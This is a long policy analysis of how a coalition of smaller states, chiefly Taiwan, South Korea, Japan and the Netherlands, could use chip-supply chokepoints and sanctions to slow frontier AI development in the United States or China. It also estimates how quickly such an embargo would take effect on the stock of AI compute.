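Kaempfer and Lowenberg (1999) argue in *Unilateral Versus Multilateral International Sanctions* that a single country with close ties to the target often has more political success than a coalition, even though it does less economic damage. They treat a government's policy as the result of competition between interest groups. Sanctions make some goods scarce, and people inside the target country who still control those goods can profit by charging more for them. In their model, partly because of these profits and partly because coalitions enforce their sanctions badly, a coalition's sanctions can weaken the opposition or strengthen groups that support the disputed policy.

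A chip embargo could have this effect. It would increase the profits of chipmakers in the target country, and developers that already owned large stocks of chips would face less competition from those that did not. Both groups might oppose a deal to end the embargo. Other developers would lose their supplies and might lobby for a deal, so the net effect would depend on which companies the government listened to. The model shows how a coalition's pressure can backfire, but it does not estimate how often this happens.

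### Why newer data point the other way

Bapat and Morgan (2009), in *Multilateral Versus Unilateral Sanctions Reconsidered*, used the TIES data and found that coalitions succeeded more often than lone senders. In the later version of the dataset, Morgan and colleagues found that, among cases with a known outcome, the target gave way at least partly in 51% of the 335 cases with several senders and 31% of the 689 cases with one.

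The two datasets may disagree because TIES includes threats, and so counts targets that gave in before a coalition acted. TIES also contains many trade disputes, so its higher success rate for coalitions may not apply to security policy.

The gap of twenty percentage points also doesn't prove that adding senders causes success. In the regressions by Bapat and colleagues, the target's costs and institutional backing had consistent effects, but the number of senders did not. The simplest explanation for these results is that coalitions help when they impose higher costs on the target or bring the backing of an institution, so a country that contributes neither may add little.

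A coalition may also be more likely to fail if it makes several demands. *Multilateral Sanctions and Foreign Policy Success* (Miers and Morgan 2002) argues that a model in which governments disagree about several issues at once can explain why coalitions fail more often than lone senders. Members with a single demand can differ only over how much of it to insist on, but members with several may also rank them differently. The target can then look for an offer that satisfies some members and isolates the others. An institution can prevent this by fixing the coalition's position in advance.

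Bapat and Morgan found support for this argument. According to Walentek's summary, coalitions in their data did best when they either had a single issue or worked through an international organisation. Walentek warns that few coalitions had several issues, so a handful of coding errors could have produced the result.

An AI coalition would probably face pressure to add demands. Some members might want a halt, while others might want a share of AI's economic benefits or relief from American tariffs. The United States could then offer lower tariffs to the members that cared most about trade, and the coalition might lose a supplier it needed without any change in American AI policy.

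### What each member contributes

*Brothers in arms* (Chowdhry, Hinz and colleagues, 2022), a study from the Kiel Institute for the World Economy, estimated how much individual countries add to a coalition. It used trade records to measure how far the sanctions on Iran in 2012 and Russia in 2014 had raised the cost of trade in each sector, then put the results into a model of the world economy to simulate what would have happened with different members.

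Sanctions by 38 countries reduced Russia's economic welfare, roughly its real income, by an estimated 1.7%. If every country in the world had imposed the same sanctions, the loss would have been 2.9%. Fewer than a fifth of the world's countries thus achieved 58% of the effect the sanctions would have had with every country taking part. A complete embargo by the same 38 countries would have reduced Russia's welfare by 5.2%, more than the milder sanctions would have even if every country had imposed them.

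Contributions varied greatly between members. Germany's sanctions cost Russia about 0.31% of its welfare, the United States' 0.15% and the Netherlands' 0.13%, while the average for all members was less than 0.05%. Among countries outside the coalition, China would have added the most to Russia's loss, 0.37 percentage points, at almost no cost to itself, followed by Vietnam with 0.15 and Belarus with 0.13. Singapore, which ranked tenth, would have added only 0.02.

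China was also the most valuable missing partner against Iran, followed by the United Arab Emirates and India. How much China would have added there is uncertain, because the study gives two figures, 1.5% and just under 1%, for the loss that the existing coalition imposed on Iran. Another simulation, which Chowdhry and colleagues cite, found that China would have added little even against Russia.

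In the Russian case, acting together also reduced the members' own losses by almost 10% on average, compared with each country imposing its sanctions alone. But the burden was very uneven. Lithuania lost 0.73% of its welfare, about six times the average. Chowdhry and colleagues calculated that equalising the losses would take a $4.8 billion fund, with $2.8 billion coming from the United States.

Germany, Poland and Ukraine would have received the most from the fund to compensate countries for sanctioning Russia. A coalition against American AI would need a similar fund for countries that gave up chip sales, but it could not expect money from the natural largest contributor, the United States, because that country would be the target.

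These estimates measure economic damage, not whether Russia or Iran would have changed its policy. They also assume that no member leaves when another joins. Even so, they suggest that a coalition should focus on recruiting a few important countries and persuading existing members to cut off more trade before it seeks many small partners.

### Control of a single input

Members differ even more when the sanctions concern one essential input. In *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World*, Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026) argue that a sender's power rises steeply as its control of such an input nears 100%. A target has almost no alternative to a sender with 95% of the supply, but it may have a workable one if the sender has 85%.

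Clayton and colleagues use financial services as their main example. After annexing Crimea in 2014, Russia developed its own payment system and connected to Chinese ones. These systems were far smaller than the Western one, but the researchers think they help explain why the 2022 financial sanctions had a somewhat muted effect.

In *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (2026), the same economists measure this power with a standard model in which a buyer can partly replace one supplier's product with another's. In the simplest version of such a model, losing suppliers that provide a share x of an input multiplies its effective cost by:

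(1 − x)^(−1/(σ − 1))

Here σ (sigma) is a number greater than 1 that measures how easily the buyer can switch between suppliers. If σ is 5, losing half the supply raises the effective cost by about 19%, losing 85% raises it by about 61%, and losing 95% more than doubles it. Going from 85% to 95% therefore raises the cost far more than a ten-point increase near 50% would.

This formula assumes that the remaining suppliers can sell as much as the buyer wants at the old price. Makers of advanced chips and machines cannot do that, because new factories take years to build. A simple example with limited capacity fits them better.

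Suppose the world produces 100 units of an input a year, the target buys all of them, and suppliers outside the coalition can raise their output by a fifth. If the coalition makes S of those units and withholds them all, the target can still buy 1.2 × (100 − S) units a year.

| Units the coalition withholds | Normal output of other suppliers | Units the target can still buy |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 60 |
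| 80 | 20 | 24 |
| 90 | 10 | 12 |
| 95 | 5 | 6 |

The target can probably keep its most important projects going with 60 units by diverting supplies from less important ones, but with 12 it has to cut even its most important projects. A coalition that makes fewer than about 17 units achieves nothing, because the other suppliers can replace everything it withholds.

The calculation does not include the number of members. A coalition of forty countries that together make 50 units leaves the target with 60, while a coalition of two that together make 90 leaves it with 12. A country that makes none of the input can still affect the result if the target could buy through it. If smugglers there obtained 10 of the coalition's 90 units for the target, the target would have 22 instead of 12.

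A coalition close to full control also loses more when a member leaves. Suppose a country that makes 10 units leaves and expands its output by a fifth, like the other outsiders. If the coalition had 50 units, the target's supply rises from 60 to 72. If it had 90, the supply doubles from 12 to 24. The target would therefore pay much more to win over a member of the stronger coalition, as the Soviet Union paid Argentina.

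The size of the target also matters. Clayton and colleagues say that an alternative with 10% of the market can let a medium-sized economy withstand much of the pressure. In the example, a buyer that needed only 10 units could get them from the remaining 12 if it outbid other customers. The United States and China use so much advanced hardware that a tenth of world supply would not be enough for either. A coalition could therefore hurt them badly with a share of the market that would leave a smaller country almost unaffected.

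However, the target may produce some of the supply itself, and recruiting more countries won't cut that off. If the target's own companies made 30 of the 100 units and could expand production by a fifth, it would keep at least 36 even if every other country joined. The share of the chip supply chain outside the great powers therefore limits what any coalition of smaller states could do.

### Who could endorse the sanctions?

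A coalition that needs an organisation to hold it together could not rely on the UN Security Council, because the United States and China can each veto sanctions against themselves. A resolution needs nine of the fifteen votes, with no permanent member voting against. The UN Charter requires a country involved in a dispute to abstain when the Council votes on how to settle it peacefully, but not when it votes on sanctions. Russia used its veto in February 2022 to block a resolution against its own invasion of Ukraine.

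No country can veto a resolution in the UN General Assembly. A two-thirds majority can recommend sanctions, but it cannot oblige anyone to impose them. In May 1951, during the Korean War, the Assembly recommended an embargo on arms, oil and other strategic goods to China. The United States led that coalition, and the Communist government in Beijing did not yet hold China's seat at the UN. In 1962 the Assembly asked its members to stop trading with South Africa, but South Africa's main trading partners kept trading with it. A vote on AI could give an embargo legitimacy but could not stop a supplier from selling.

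Smaller organisations may be better at stopping their members from undermining sanctions. The political scientists Bryan Early and Robert Spice examined which countries helped the target by trading with it in 164 sanctions episodes between 1950 and 2002. In Cato Unbound's *Explaining Which International Organizations Can Best Contribute to the Success*, Early reports that members of the European Union and the Arab League were much less likely to undermine sanctions imposed by their own organisation. Sanctions by the UN and by the larger organisations for the Americas and Africa had no such effect on their members.

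Early attributes this to small organisations being able to watch their members more closely and agree more easily. But the comparison covers only five organisations, so size may not be the reason. EU sanctions, for example, are law in every member state, unlike the Arab League's. The EU result is still striking, because when the EU had not joined the sanctions, its members were more likely than other countries to trade with the sanctioned states.

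The EU would be the strongest existing body for an AI coalition. Its law would bind ASML and every other European supplier. But new sanctions normally need the agreement of all 27 governments, so the United States or China could block them by winning over just one. The EU also cannot bind Japan, South Korea or Taiwan. NATO and the G7 group of rich democracies include some of the same countries, but both decide by consensus and the United States belongs to both. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations includes neither the United States nor China, but it also decides by consensus, and its members trade heavily with China.

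The main suppliers would therefore probably have to create their own body. It could manage the compensation fund, check export records and require members to give notice before resuming sales. Taiwan would need a special form of membership because most countries do not recognise it as a state. The World Trade Organization solved that problem by admitting it as a separate customs territory.

In Drezner's account, governments hesitate to break an organisation's sanctions partly because they value its other benefits. A country that defied the EU would risk its standing in a system of trade, subsidies and law. A new organisation that existed only to run an AI embargo would have no other benefits to offer, which would be a serious weakness unless its members tied it to something they wanted to keep, such as access to each other's markets or a guaranteed supply of chips.

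## Which parts of the AI chip supply chain do smaller states control?

Companies in smaller states do most of the physical work of making an AI chip. Factories in Taiwan and South Korea make nearly all of the main components, using Dutch and Japanese machines and Japanese chemicals. American companies design the chips and sell much of the other equipment the factories need, and China refines many of the minerals.

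Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measured how concentrated each step of the supply chain is by summing the squares of the suppliers' percentage market shares. A market with one supplier scores 10,000, and American regulators consider anything above 1,800 highly concentrated. The use of frontier AI models scores about 1,150 and cloud computing 1,410, while the advanced packaging of AI chips scores 8,100 and EUV lithography 10,000.

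A supplier with a high score may still be unable to hurt its customers by charging more. Akimitsu points out that when an input makes up a tiny share of a product's cost, as the metal gallium does in a chip, buyers can pay several times the usual price and barely notice. But they cannot make the product without the input. A coalition would therefore achieve little by taxing its exports of such inputs, and would have to refuse to sell them.

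### From design to data centre

Engineers at a company such as Nvidia use specialised software to design a processor. A factory then builds it on a thin disc of silicon called a wafer. The factory deposits a layer of material on the wafer, coats it with a light-sensitive chemical called photoresist, and prints a pattern on it from a mask that carries the design. Etching machines remove the unwanted material. The factory repeats this cycle dozens of times. A packaging plant then mounts the processor beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory, and an assembler installs the finished chip in a server.

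| Step | Leading suppliers | Market share | Time to replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design software | Synopsys and Cadence (United States), Siemens EDA (German-owned, based in the United States) | 74% for the top three | Several years for China |
| Processor design | Nvidia (United States) | 86% | China has weaker designs of its own |
| Silicon wafers | Shin-Etsu and Sumco (Japan), GlobalWafers (Taiwan), Siltronic (Germany), SK Siltron (South Korea) | 90% for the top five | 2–4 years |
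| Photoresist | JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo and Shin-Etsu (Japan) | Over 90% for Japan | 1–3 years |
| EUV mask blanks and inspection | Hoya, AGC and Lasertec (Japan) | Nearly all | 3–5 years |
| EUV lithography | ASML (Netherlands) | 100% | 5–15 years |
| Etching tools | Lam Research and Applied Materials (United States), Tokyo Electron (Japan) | United States 59%, Japan 29%, China 11% | Several years for China |
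| Deposition tools | Applied Materials and Lam Research (United States), Tokyo Electron (Japan), ASM International (Netherlands) | United States 61%, Japan 15%, Netherlands 11%, China 7% | Several years for China |
| Leading-edge fabrication | TSMC (Taiwan), Samsung (South Korea), Intel (United States) | 92% in Taiwan | 3–5 years |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (United States) | 57%, 22% and 21% | 2–4 years |
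| Advanced packaging | TSMC (Taiwan) | 90% | 1–3 years |
| Servers | Hon Hai and Wistron (Taiwan) | Mostly Taiwanese companies | Up to 2 years |

Most of the shares come from Akimitsu. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calculated the shares for etching and deposition tools from 2024 sales. The replacement times are rough estimates, because few countries have ever had to replace one of these suppliers from scratch. Where American companies lead, the replacement time applies only to China.

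Akimitsu's figure of 92% for Taiwan is based on research published in 2021, before TSMC opened its plant in Arizona, so the share is probably lower now. Scher and colleagues put TSMC's share of the processors in AI chips at about 90%. Tung (2026), in *Taiwan at the Core*, puts Taiwan's share of the whole foundry market, which covers all chips that factories make for other companies, at more than 78%.

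Akimitsu reports only SK Hynix's share of high-bandwidth memory, but the concentration score implies that Samsung and Micron split the rest almost equally. SK Hynix and Samsung, both South Korean, would then hold nearly 80% of the market. An unsigned market analysis, closelooknet's *Who Owns the AI Chip Buildout?* (2026), puts their combined share at about 88%. The photoresist figure comes from the same analysis, so it is less reliable than the others.

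Japan's position in the chip supply chain is stronger than its reputation suggests. Lin's *Beyond TSMC and EUV* used data from about 2021 to look for overlooked chokepoints. Two Japanese companies, Screen and Tokyo Electron, sold 96% of the machines that coat wafers with photoresist. Two other Japanese companies sold 91% of the electron-beam machines used to make masks, which can also draw patterns without a mask. Japan also supplied 53% of advanced masks, compared with 40% for the United States and 7% for Taiwan.

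A large market share does not always give a country a chokepoint, however. Japan had 88% of the market for wafer-handling equipment, but Lin notes that the machines are relatively simple and that companies in five other countries and territories make them too. Chemicals can also be easier to replace than their market shares suggest. South Korea built up its own suppliers after Japan restricted exports of chipmaking chemicals to it in 2019 (Liu, 2026, *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*).

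Server assembly is the easiest step to move. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) notes that Nvidia's annual report names Hon Hai, Wistron and Fabrinet as contractors. Taiwanese assemblers already have factories in Mexico and have been setting up more in Texas, so a coalition could disrupt this work only temporarily.

### How an EUV machine works

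EUV machines use light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre), compared with 193 for the older immersion DUV machines. Shorter wavelengths can print finer patterns. But air and glass absorb EUV light, so the machines have to work in a near-vacuum and guide the light with mirrors instead of lenses.

The light itself is hard to produce. ASML describes a generator that fires droplets of molten tin at 70 metres per second. A weak laser pulse flattens each droplet, and a much stronger pulse then turns it into plasma, a gas of charged particles that reaches hundreds of thousands of degrees and gives off EUV light. The machine repeats this 50,000 times a second. TRUMPF, a German company, developed the laser, which strengthens its pulses in several stages before they reach the tin.

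Each explosion also scatters tin, which would ruin the mirror that collects the light. A flow of gas in front of the mirror turns the fragments into vapour and carries them away, according to Bits&Chips' *Tracing the path of light through an EUV scanner*. The mirror still gets dirty, and engineers have to replace it after well over a year.

The German company Zeiss makes all the mirrors. They consist of alternating layers of molybdenum and silicon, each a few nanometres thick, and van Gerven reports that about 30% of the light is lost at every one. The losses multiply. If each mirror reflects a share r of the light, the share left after n mirrors is:

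rⁿ

With ten mirrors that each reflect 70% of the light, about 2.8% reaches the end. If a rival's mirrors reflected 60%, only 0.6% would get through, and the machine would need more than four times as long to expose each wafer. A copy that was slightly worse in each part could therefore be far too slow for a factory. ASML's latest standard EUV model processes 230 wafers an hour, according to ASML's *Annual Report 2025*.

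The light source of an ASML lithography machine has more than 450,000 components, according to Dylan in *Challenges to Chokepoints*, an essay by a former official of the UK AI Security Institute. ASML has 5,100 suppliers, some with no substitute. In its annual report, quoted by longform.social, ASML warns that it would be "materially unable to conduct its business" if Zeiss could not maintain its production.

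ASML and Zeiss began working together on EUV in 1998, and ASML shipped its first machine for high-volume production in 2018. A new competitor might need less than twenty years, because it would know that the method works and could hire experienced people. In *Technological Chokepoints*, Sim, Smith and Kakkad (2026) still expect a replacement to take years. They find no other company that could commercially supply the machines, which cost at least $220 million each.

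No other way of printing fine patterns is close to replacing EUV. The best-known alternative is nanoimprint lithography, in which a machine stamps the pattern onto the wafer. The Japanese company Canon has invested in it for years, but Dylan reports that nobody has yet made stamps whose tiny features survive repeated use.

#### Dependence on ASML's engineers

Chipmakers rely on ASML to keep their EUV machines running. ASML stations engineers at their factories, and some of the engineers' skills come only from practice. Dylan gives the example of replacing the wiring around the nozzle that fires the tin. ASML also monitors its machines remotely and says it can account for every EUV machine it has installed.

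ASML's customers keep buying from it long after their machines are delivered, so the Dutch government could restrict parts and services as well as new machines. ASML's *Annual Report 2025* attributes €8.2 billion of the company's €32.7 billion in sales to service and upgrades. The share was about 30% in the second quarter of 2026, based on figures from ASML (2026). These figures overstate how much upkeep the machines need, because they include optional improvements to older machines.

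The Dutch government would have less control over ASML's engineers. ASML has sites in twelve American states, including Arizona, Oregon and Texas, where chip factories operate. The US government could encourage engineers there to keep working whatever the Dutch government decided. The engineers would eventually run short of parts, particularly new mirrors from Zeiss.

### American technology in foreign factories

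The Netherlands cannot make EUV machines without the United States. ASML builds their light source in San Diego, in a division that grew out of the American company Cymer (Casteels 2026, *Why ASML's Semiconductor Monopoly Doesn't Give Europe Strategic Control*). It also tested its next, 1,000-watt light source there, according to heise online's *EUV Lithography*.

The dependence goes back to the origins of the technology. American government laboratories did much of the early EUV research. After Congress cut the funding in 1996, Intel set up a group of companies to continue it. ASML was allowed to join, while trade tensions with Japan kept out its rivals Nikon and Canon. Dylan says ASML still makes its EUV machines under a licence from the US Department of Energy. ASML acquired more technology when it bought Silicon Valley Group, an American lithography company. It still runs that company's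 Connecticut site, which is its largest research base outside Europe.

If the United States had to replace ASML, it would have a head start over China because it already has the factory for the light source, many of the engineers and the original research. It would still lack Zeiss's mirrors, Trumpf's lasers and ASML's experience in assembling the whole machine.

The factories in Taiwan and South Korea also depend on American equipment. CSET found that American companies had 86% of the market for physical vapour deposition tools and 78% for chemical vapour deposition tools. In Lin's older data, they also had 96% of the market for chip design software. Washington could therefore disrupt factories in the states imposing the embargo, including through the foreign direct product rule.

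China has a different kind of leverage over the same factories, through the materials they use. Akimitsu reports that China produces about 99% of the world's primary gallium, 87% of its silicon metal and 79% of its tungsten. These shares are high mostly because of China's refining capacity, since some of the materials are plentiful elsewhere. Other countries could build refineries, but that would take time.

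The negotiations over ASML's sales to China offer some evidence of how this mutual dependence works in practice. Dylan interviewed former senior American and Dutch officials about the talks that led to the Dutch controls on immersion DUV machines. One American told him that "the Netherlands was doing this because the United States was forcing them to". None of the former American officials said fear of Dutch retaliation had made them hesitate to extend American law to ASML's machines. They mostly cited a wish to preserve alliances.

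The officials may have played down Dutch influence in hindsight, and the Dutch government never threatened to withhold EUV machines from American customers. The interviews are therefore better evidence about the Netherlands acting alone than about a coalition that also controlled memory and fabrication. But they suggest that Washington won't treat a chokepoint as a threat until its owner shows some willingness to use it.

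### What each great power could lose

The United States depends heavily on smaller states for AI chips, but more at some steps than others. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) tracked how much of the world's supply of chip components went to the four leading American designers, Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon. By the second half of 2025, they were buying nearly all of the high-bandwidth memory. They also used 80–85% of TSMC's capacity for the kind of packaging AI chips need. They bought only about 11% of leading-edge wafers in 2024 and 2025, because phones, computers and networking equipment use those wafers too.

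A wafer shortage would therefore be easier to manage than a shortage of memory or packaging. AI companies could outbid phone makers for the remaining wafers, but not for memory, because they already bought almost all of it. Epoch AI expected the memory shortage to last through 2027, and customers had reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix.

American chip production is growing. TSMC has made advanced processors in Arizona since late 2024, and in October 2025 it and Nvidia presented the first wafer of Nvidia's Blackwell AI chips made there. At the time, the chips still had to go to Taiwan for packaging. Intel makes leading-edge chips in Arizona, Samsung has built a plant in Texas, and Micron is building memory plants in Idaho.

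These factories reduce dependence on Taiwan more than on Japan and the Netherlands, because each one still needs EUV machines, photoresist and masks. A factory in Arizona is under American law, but the spare mirrors for its EUV machines still come from Germany.

The coalition's position will weaken if it waits, because an embargo cannot withhold chipmaking machines that have already reached American factories. ASML sold 48 EUV machines in 2025. It planned to raise its capacity by 30% in 2027 and possibly by another 30% in 2028, and customers were still raising their forecasts, according to Gore-Langton (2026), in *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans*.

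Sanctions would cut China off from much less of this supply, because its access is already limited. ASML says it has never shipped an EUV machine there. In July 2026 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told the company that the US government believed one might have reached China. ASML denied this. Existing controls also restrict China's access to high-bandwidth memory and the most precise immersion DUV machines.

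A new embargo could still hurt China. Chinese customers bought 33% of ASML's machines by number in 2025, down from 41% the year before, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML projects $71 billion in revenue by 2030*. They also need parts and service for the machines they already own. China's chip factories use Japanese chemicals and coating equipment, and any Nvidia chips that the United States lets China buy come from factories in Taiwan.

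A Nikkei Asia analysis, published by KrASIA as *China snaps up US chip tools via Southeast Asia*, found that the Netherlands and Japan remained China's main foreign sources of chipmaking machines in 2025. Imports from Singapore and Malaysia overtook those from the United States, partly because American toolmakers ship from there. Singapore and Malaysia would therefore be useful members of a coalition against China, even though neither makes leading-edge AI processors.

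The United States may remove some of this leverage. The MATCH Act, a bill before Congress, would ban the sale and servicing of advanced machines to Chinese chipmakers. It would give the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to adopt matching rules before the United States extended its own controls to their machines. The Dutch government called the bill's reach over ASML unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc (2026), in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). On 26 November the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the restrictions went much too far and that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" (Quell (2026), in *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*).

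If the bill passes, a coalition would have even less to withhold from China. The Dutch government is also resisting further limits on sales that an AI embargo would have to stop.

A coalition that wants to treat the United States and China equally could not rely only on a ban on new EUV machines, which would block American expansion but take nothing from China. To put comparable pressure on China, the coalition would have to cut off older machines, spare parts and chemicals, some of which China could replace sooner.

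### The smallest workable coalition

Every step in chipmaking is necessary. A factory that lacks only photoresist can't make chips, so a state that fully controlled one irreplaceable step could in theory stop production by itself. In practice, none of the main suppliers could completely stop production alone.

Taiwan could stop the most production at once. If it refused to supply chips, it would remove about 90% of AI processors and most advanced packaging from the market. The United States would still have factories at home, including TSMC's in Arizona, and could buy from Samsung.

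South Korea could withhold nearly four-fifths of high-bandwidth memory. The main alternative would be Micron, which is an American company but makes most of its high-bandwidth memory in Taiwan and Japan.

Japan comes closest to being able to stop every leading-edge chip factory, because they all use Japanese mask blanks, photoresist and coating machines. But factories keep stocks, and US chemical companies could expand their production, so a Japanese embargo would probably lose force sooner than a Dutch one.

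The Netherlands and Germany could block almost all new EUV capacity. The blog post *The EU could hold AI capabilities development hostage if they wanted to* argues that the European Union could eventually halt AI chip production through ASML and Zeiss alone. Its author accepts that existing machines would keep running for a while and is unsure how much upkeep they need. European action alone could therefore slow the growth of production long before it stopped production. Casteels points out that export control is a national power in the EU, so the Dutch and German governments would make the decision.

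The smallest coalition that could cut off nearly all new leading-edge AI chips for years therefore probably has four members: Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. Taiwan and South Korea would cut off most processors, packaging and memory. Japan would stop Micron's production in Japan and withhold materials from factories in the United States. The Netherlands would prevent the United States from making up the shortfall by equipping more factories.

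| Who refuses to supply | What stops | What the United States could still use |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | Most AI processors and packaging | American factories, Samsung and South Korean memory |
| South Korea | Nearly four-fifths of high-bandwidth memory | TSMC's processors and Micron's memory |
| Japan | Key materials for every leading-edge factory | Stocks, then new suppliers |
| Netherlands and Germany | New EUV machines and many spare parts | Machines already in place |
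| Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands | Nearly all new leading-edge AI chips | Stocks and a small, shrinking output at home |

Germany would be a valuable fifth member because Zeiss and Trumpf make the EUV machine's mirrors and lasers, the two hardest parts to copy. If Germany stayed out, the two companies could sell those parts to an American project to rebuild the machine, whose light source is already made in San Diego.

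The coalition could stop selling AI chips but keep supplying processors for phones and cars, which would spare most of the leading-edge market. Scher and colleagues note that customs officials or inspectors could recognise current AI chips by their large amount of high-bandwidth memory and their circuits for multiplying tables of numbers, but chip designers would have a reason to disguise AI chips or build them differently.

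The same coalition could not stop China's chipmaking as completely. Chinese factories make AI processors with immersion DUV machines they already own, and they would keep using those machines until they wore out or were replaced by local ones. If the coalition stopped production of new leading-edge chips, China would still make less advanced ones.

### If Taiwan or South Korea stays out

If Taiwan stayed out, TSMC could keep making processors, and the main shortage would be memory. South Korea would withhold its memory, and Japan would block what Micron makes there. American designers would be left with Micron's output in Taiwan, which is only part of the company's 21% share of the world market. They might also use chips that need no high-bandwidth memory. Cerebras, an American company, already makes a wafer-sized processor that keeps much of its data in memory on the chip. Such designs could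 keep some projects going, but they could not quickly replace the missing supply.

To stop TSMC as well, Japan and the Netherlands would have to cut off Taiwan's supply of materials and spare parts, or make Taiwan promise not to supply the great powers. Either would put pressure on a small democracy and endanger the coalition members' own supply of chips for cars, phones and industry. Taiwan depends on American arms, so it would probably not stop TSMC without this pressure.

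If South Korea stayed out, the coalition would have a different gap, because Samsung makes both processors and high-bandwidth memory and can package them together. SK Hynix would also keep selling memory. American designers would need new factories for the processors they now order from TSMC, but they would need few wafers relative to the whole industry's output.

If Taiwan makes 92% of leading-edge processors, about 8% of capacity lies elsewhere, mostly with Samsung and Intel. The four American designers used about 11% of the world's leading-edge wafers in 2024 and 2025, so the factories outside Taiwan could in principle cover some 70% of that demand if they all switched to AI chips. This estimate is rough, because the two figures define "leading-edge" differently and AI demand has grown since. Designers would also need a year or more to adapt their chips to another company's process, and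 that company's factories might produce more defective ones. Still, South Korea could help to restore a large part of the supply within a few years.

Japan and the Netherlands could respond by restricting supplies to Samsung and SK Hynix, but South Korea has more experience than most countries replacing Japanese chemicals. If both Taiwan and South Korea stayed out, the remaining members could still block new EUV machines and withhold materials. But they could not stop finished chips from leaving the factories, so they would have to wait for stocks to run down and machines to fail.

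## How quickly would a chip embargo slow a frontier AI project?

An embargo on AI chips would slow the growth of a project's computing power, but developers could keep using the chips they already have. The project would therefore fall behind its plans gradually, at a rate that would depend on how many chips were already installed compared with the number sold each year.

### The stock of chips and the flow of new ones

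Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. If growth is steady and nobody retires a chip, the installed stock equals yearly sales at the current rate divided by the natural logarithm of the growth factor:

stock = yearly sales ÷ ln 2.5 ≈ 1.1 × yearly sales

Sales figures from the end of 2025 give the same ratio. By then, companies had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s (an Nvidia processor that researchers use as a unit of computing power), according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Figures in Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* imply sales of about 4.5 million H100 equivalents in the last quarter of 2025, an annual rate of 18 million.

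On this trend, the stock would grow to about 6.3 times today's size in two years without an embargo. If sales stayed at their current level, it would grow to about 2.8 times today's size. If deliveries stopped completely, it would not grow, and after two years developers would have less than a sixth of the computing power they had expected.

Growth in AI chip sales might slow even without an embargo. Epoch AI expected spending on AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, and doubted that it could keep rising quickly unless AI greatly accelerated economic growth. If sales grew only 1.5-fold a year, the stock of chips would reach 3.8 times today's size in two years instead of 6.3 times, and developers would lose less from an embargo.

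An embargo would also prevent a project from replacing chips that fail. Failures matter little while new chips keep arriving. Epoch AI found that older generations of Nvidia chips tend to make up less than half of the total computing power about four years after their launch, because so many newer chips have been added. If, hypothetically, a tenth of the chips failed each year under an embargo, about a fifth of the stock would be gone after two years.

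In the first months of an embargo, though, working capacity would grow as developers installed chips they had already bought. If installation takes one quarter, about 16 million of the 20 million H100 equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were in use, and installing the rest would have raised working capacity by a quarter. If it takes two quarters, about 12 million were in use, and the increase would have been about two-thirds. The lower figure is more likely now, since CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, had cut its installation time from about three months to weeks by late 2025.

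An embargo would also leave the United States with its lead in computing power, although China could narrow that lead with chips from its own factories. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 had ended up in the United States.

### Chips, machines and spare parts

If Taiwan and South Korea joined, the coalition could withhold finished chips, which would take effect much sooner than withholding what the factories need to make them.

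| What the coalition withholds | When computing power falls behind the trend | Stock after two years, compared with today |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 6.3 times |
| New chipmaking machines | Probably after a year or more | 2.8 times, if output stays flat |
| New machines, spare parts and service | Within months to two years | 2.0 times, if output halves every year |
| All new chips | Within one or two quarters | Unchanged |

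The times are rough estimates. A factory needs months to install and adjust a new machine, and a wafer then spends months in production. Machines delivered shortly before an embargo would therefore keep raising output after it began, so 2.8 is probably too low for an embargo on machines alone.

Chipmakers could also switch existing capacity from phones to AI. If that immediately doubled the output of AI chips, the stock would reach 4.7 times today's size in two years. But the supply of packaging and high-bandwidth memory would have to grow too. Those inputs, not processor dies, limited AI chip production in 2025, according to a March 2026 headline in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

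Better designs can also raise computing power without new machines. Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, shipped about 65% more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, but their combined computing power doubled because the newer chips were more powerful.

Withholding spare parts and service would reduce chip output rather than hold it steady. A breakdown that needed ASML's engineers could stop an EUV machine within weeks, while the mirror nearest the light source can last for more than a year. Nobody knows how quickly output would fall, because no large group of EUV machines has ever run without ASML's support. Factories could take parts from some machines to keep others running, and would presumably prioritize their most valuable products, including AI chips.

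If output did halve every year, the computing power added would never exceed about 1.3 times today's stock, however long the embargo lasted. Total computing power would eventually level off, but at more than double today's level. The coalition would have to keep the embargo in force for years to get most of the effect.

### Stockpiles and advance warning

In *The Closing Window*, a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, Barnett (2026) warns that states expecting a ban on advanced AI might stockpile chips beforehand. He is writing about a ban agreed by the major governments, but an embargo by smaller states would give the United States and China the same incentive, and the coalition would be hard to assemble in secret.

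A target gains from delay even if it doesn't rush to buy chips. If the stock of chips keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, or about 8% a month, it would grow by nearly 60% during six months of negotiations. If the coalition took two years to agree on a complete embargo, the embargo would freeze the stock at more than six times its present size.

Extra purchases would add less than this ordinary growth. Chipmakers can't quickly expand production, so a country could stockpile faster mainly by outbidding other customers. The United States already receives most new AI chips. If its share would otherwise stay at 72%, buying the world's entire output would raise its deliveries by less than 40%.

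A targeted country might do better to stockpile what its own chip factories need. High-bandwidth memory, spare mirrors and mask blanks could keep domestic production going after imports stopped. Photoresist is less suitable because it usually keeps for less than a year. China has already stocked up on memory and lithography machines before controls on them took effect.

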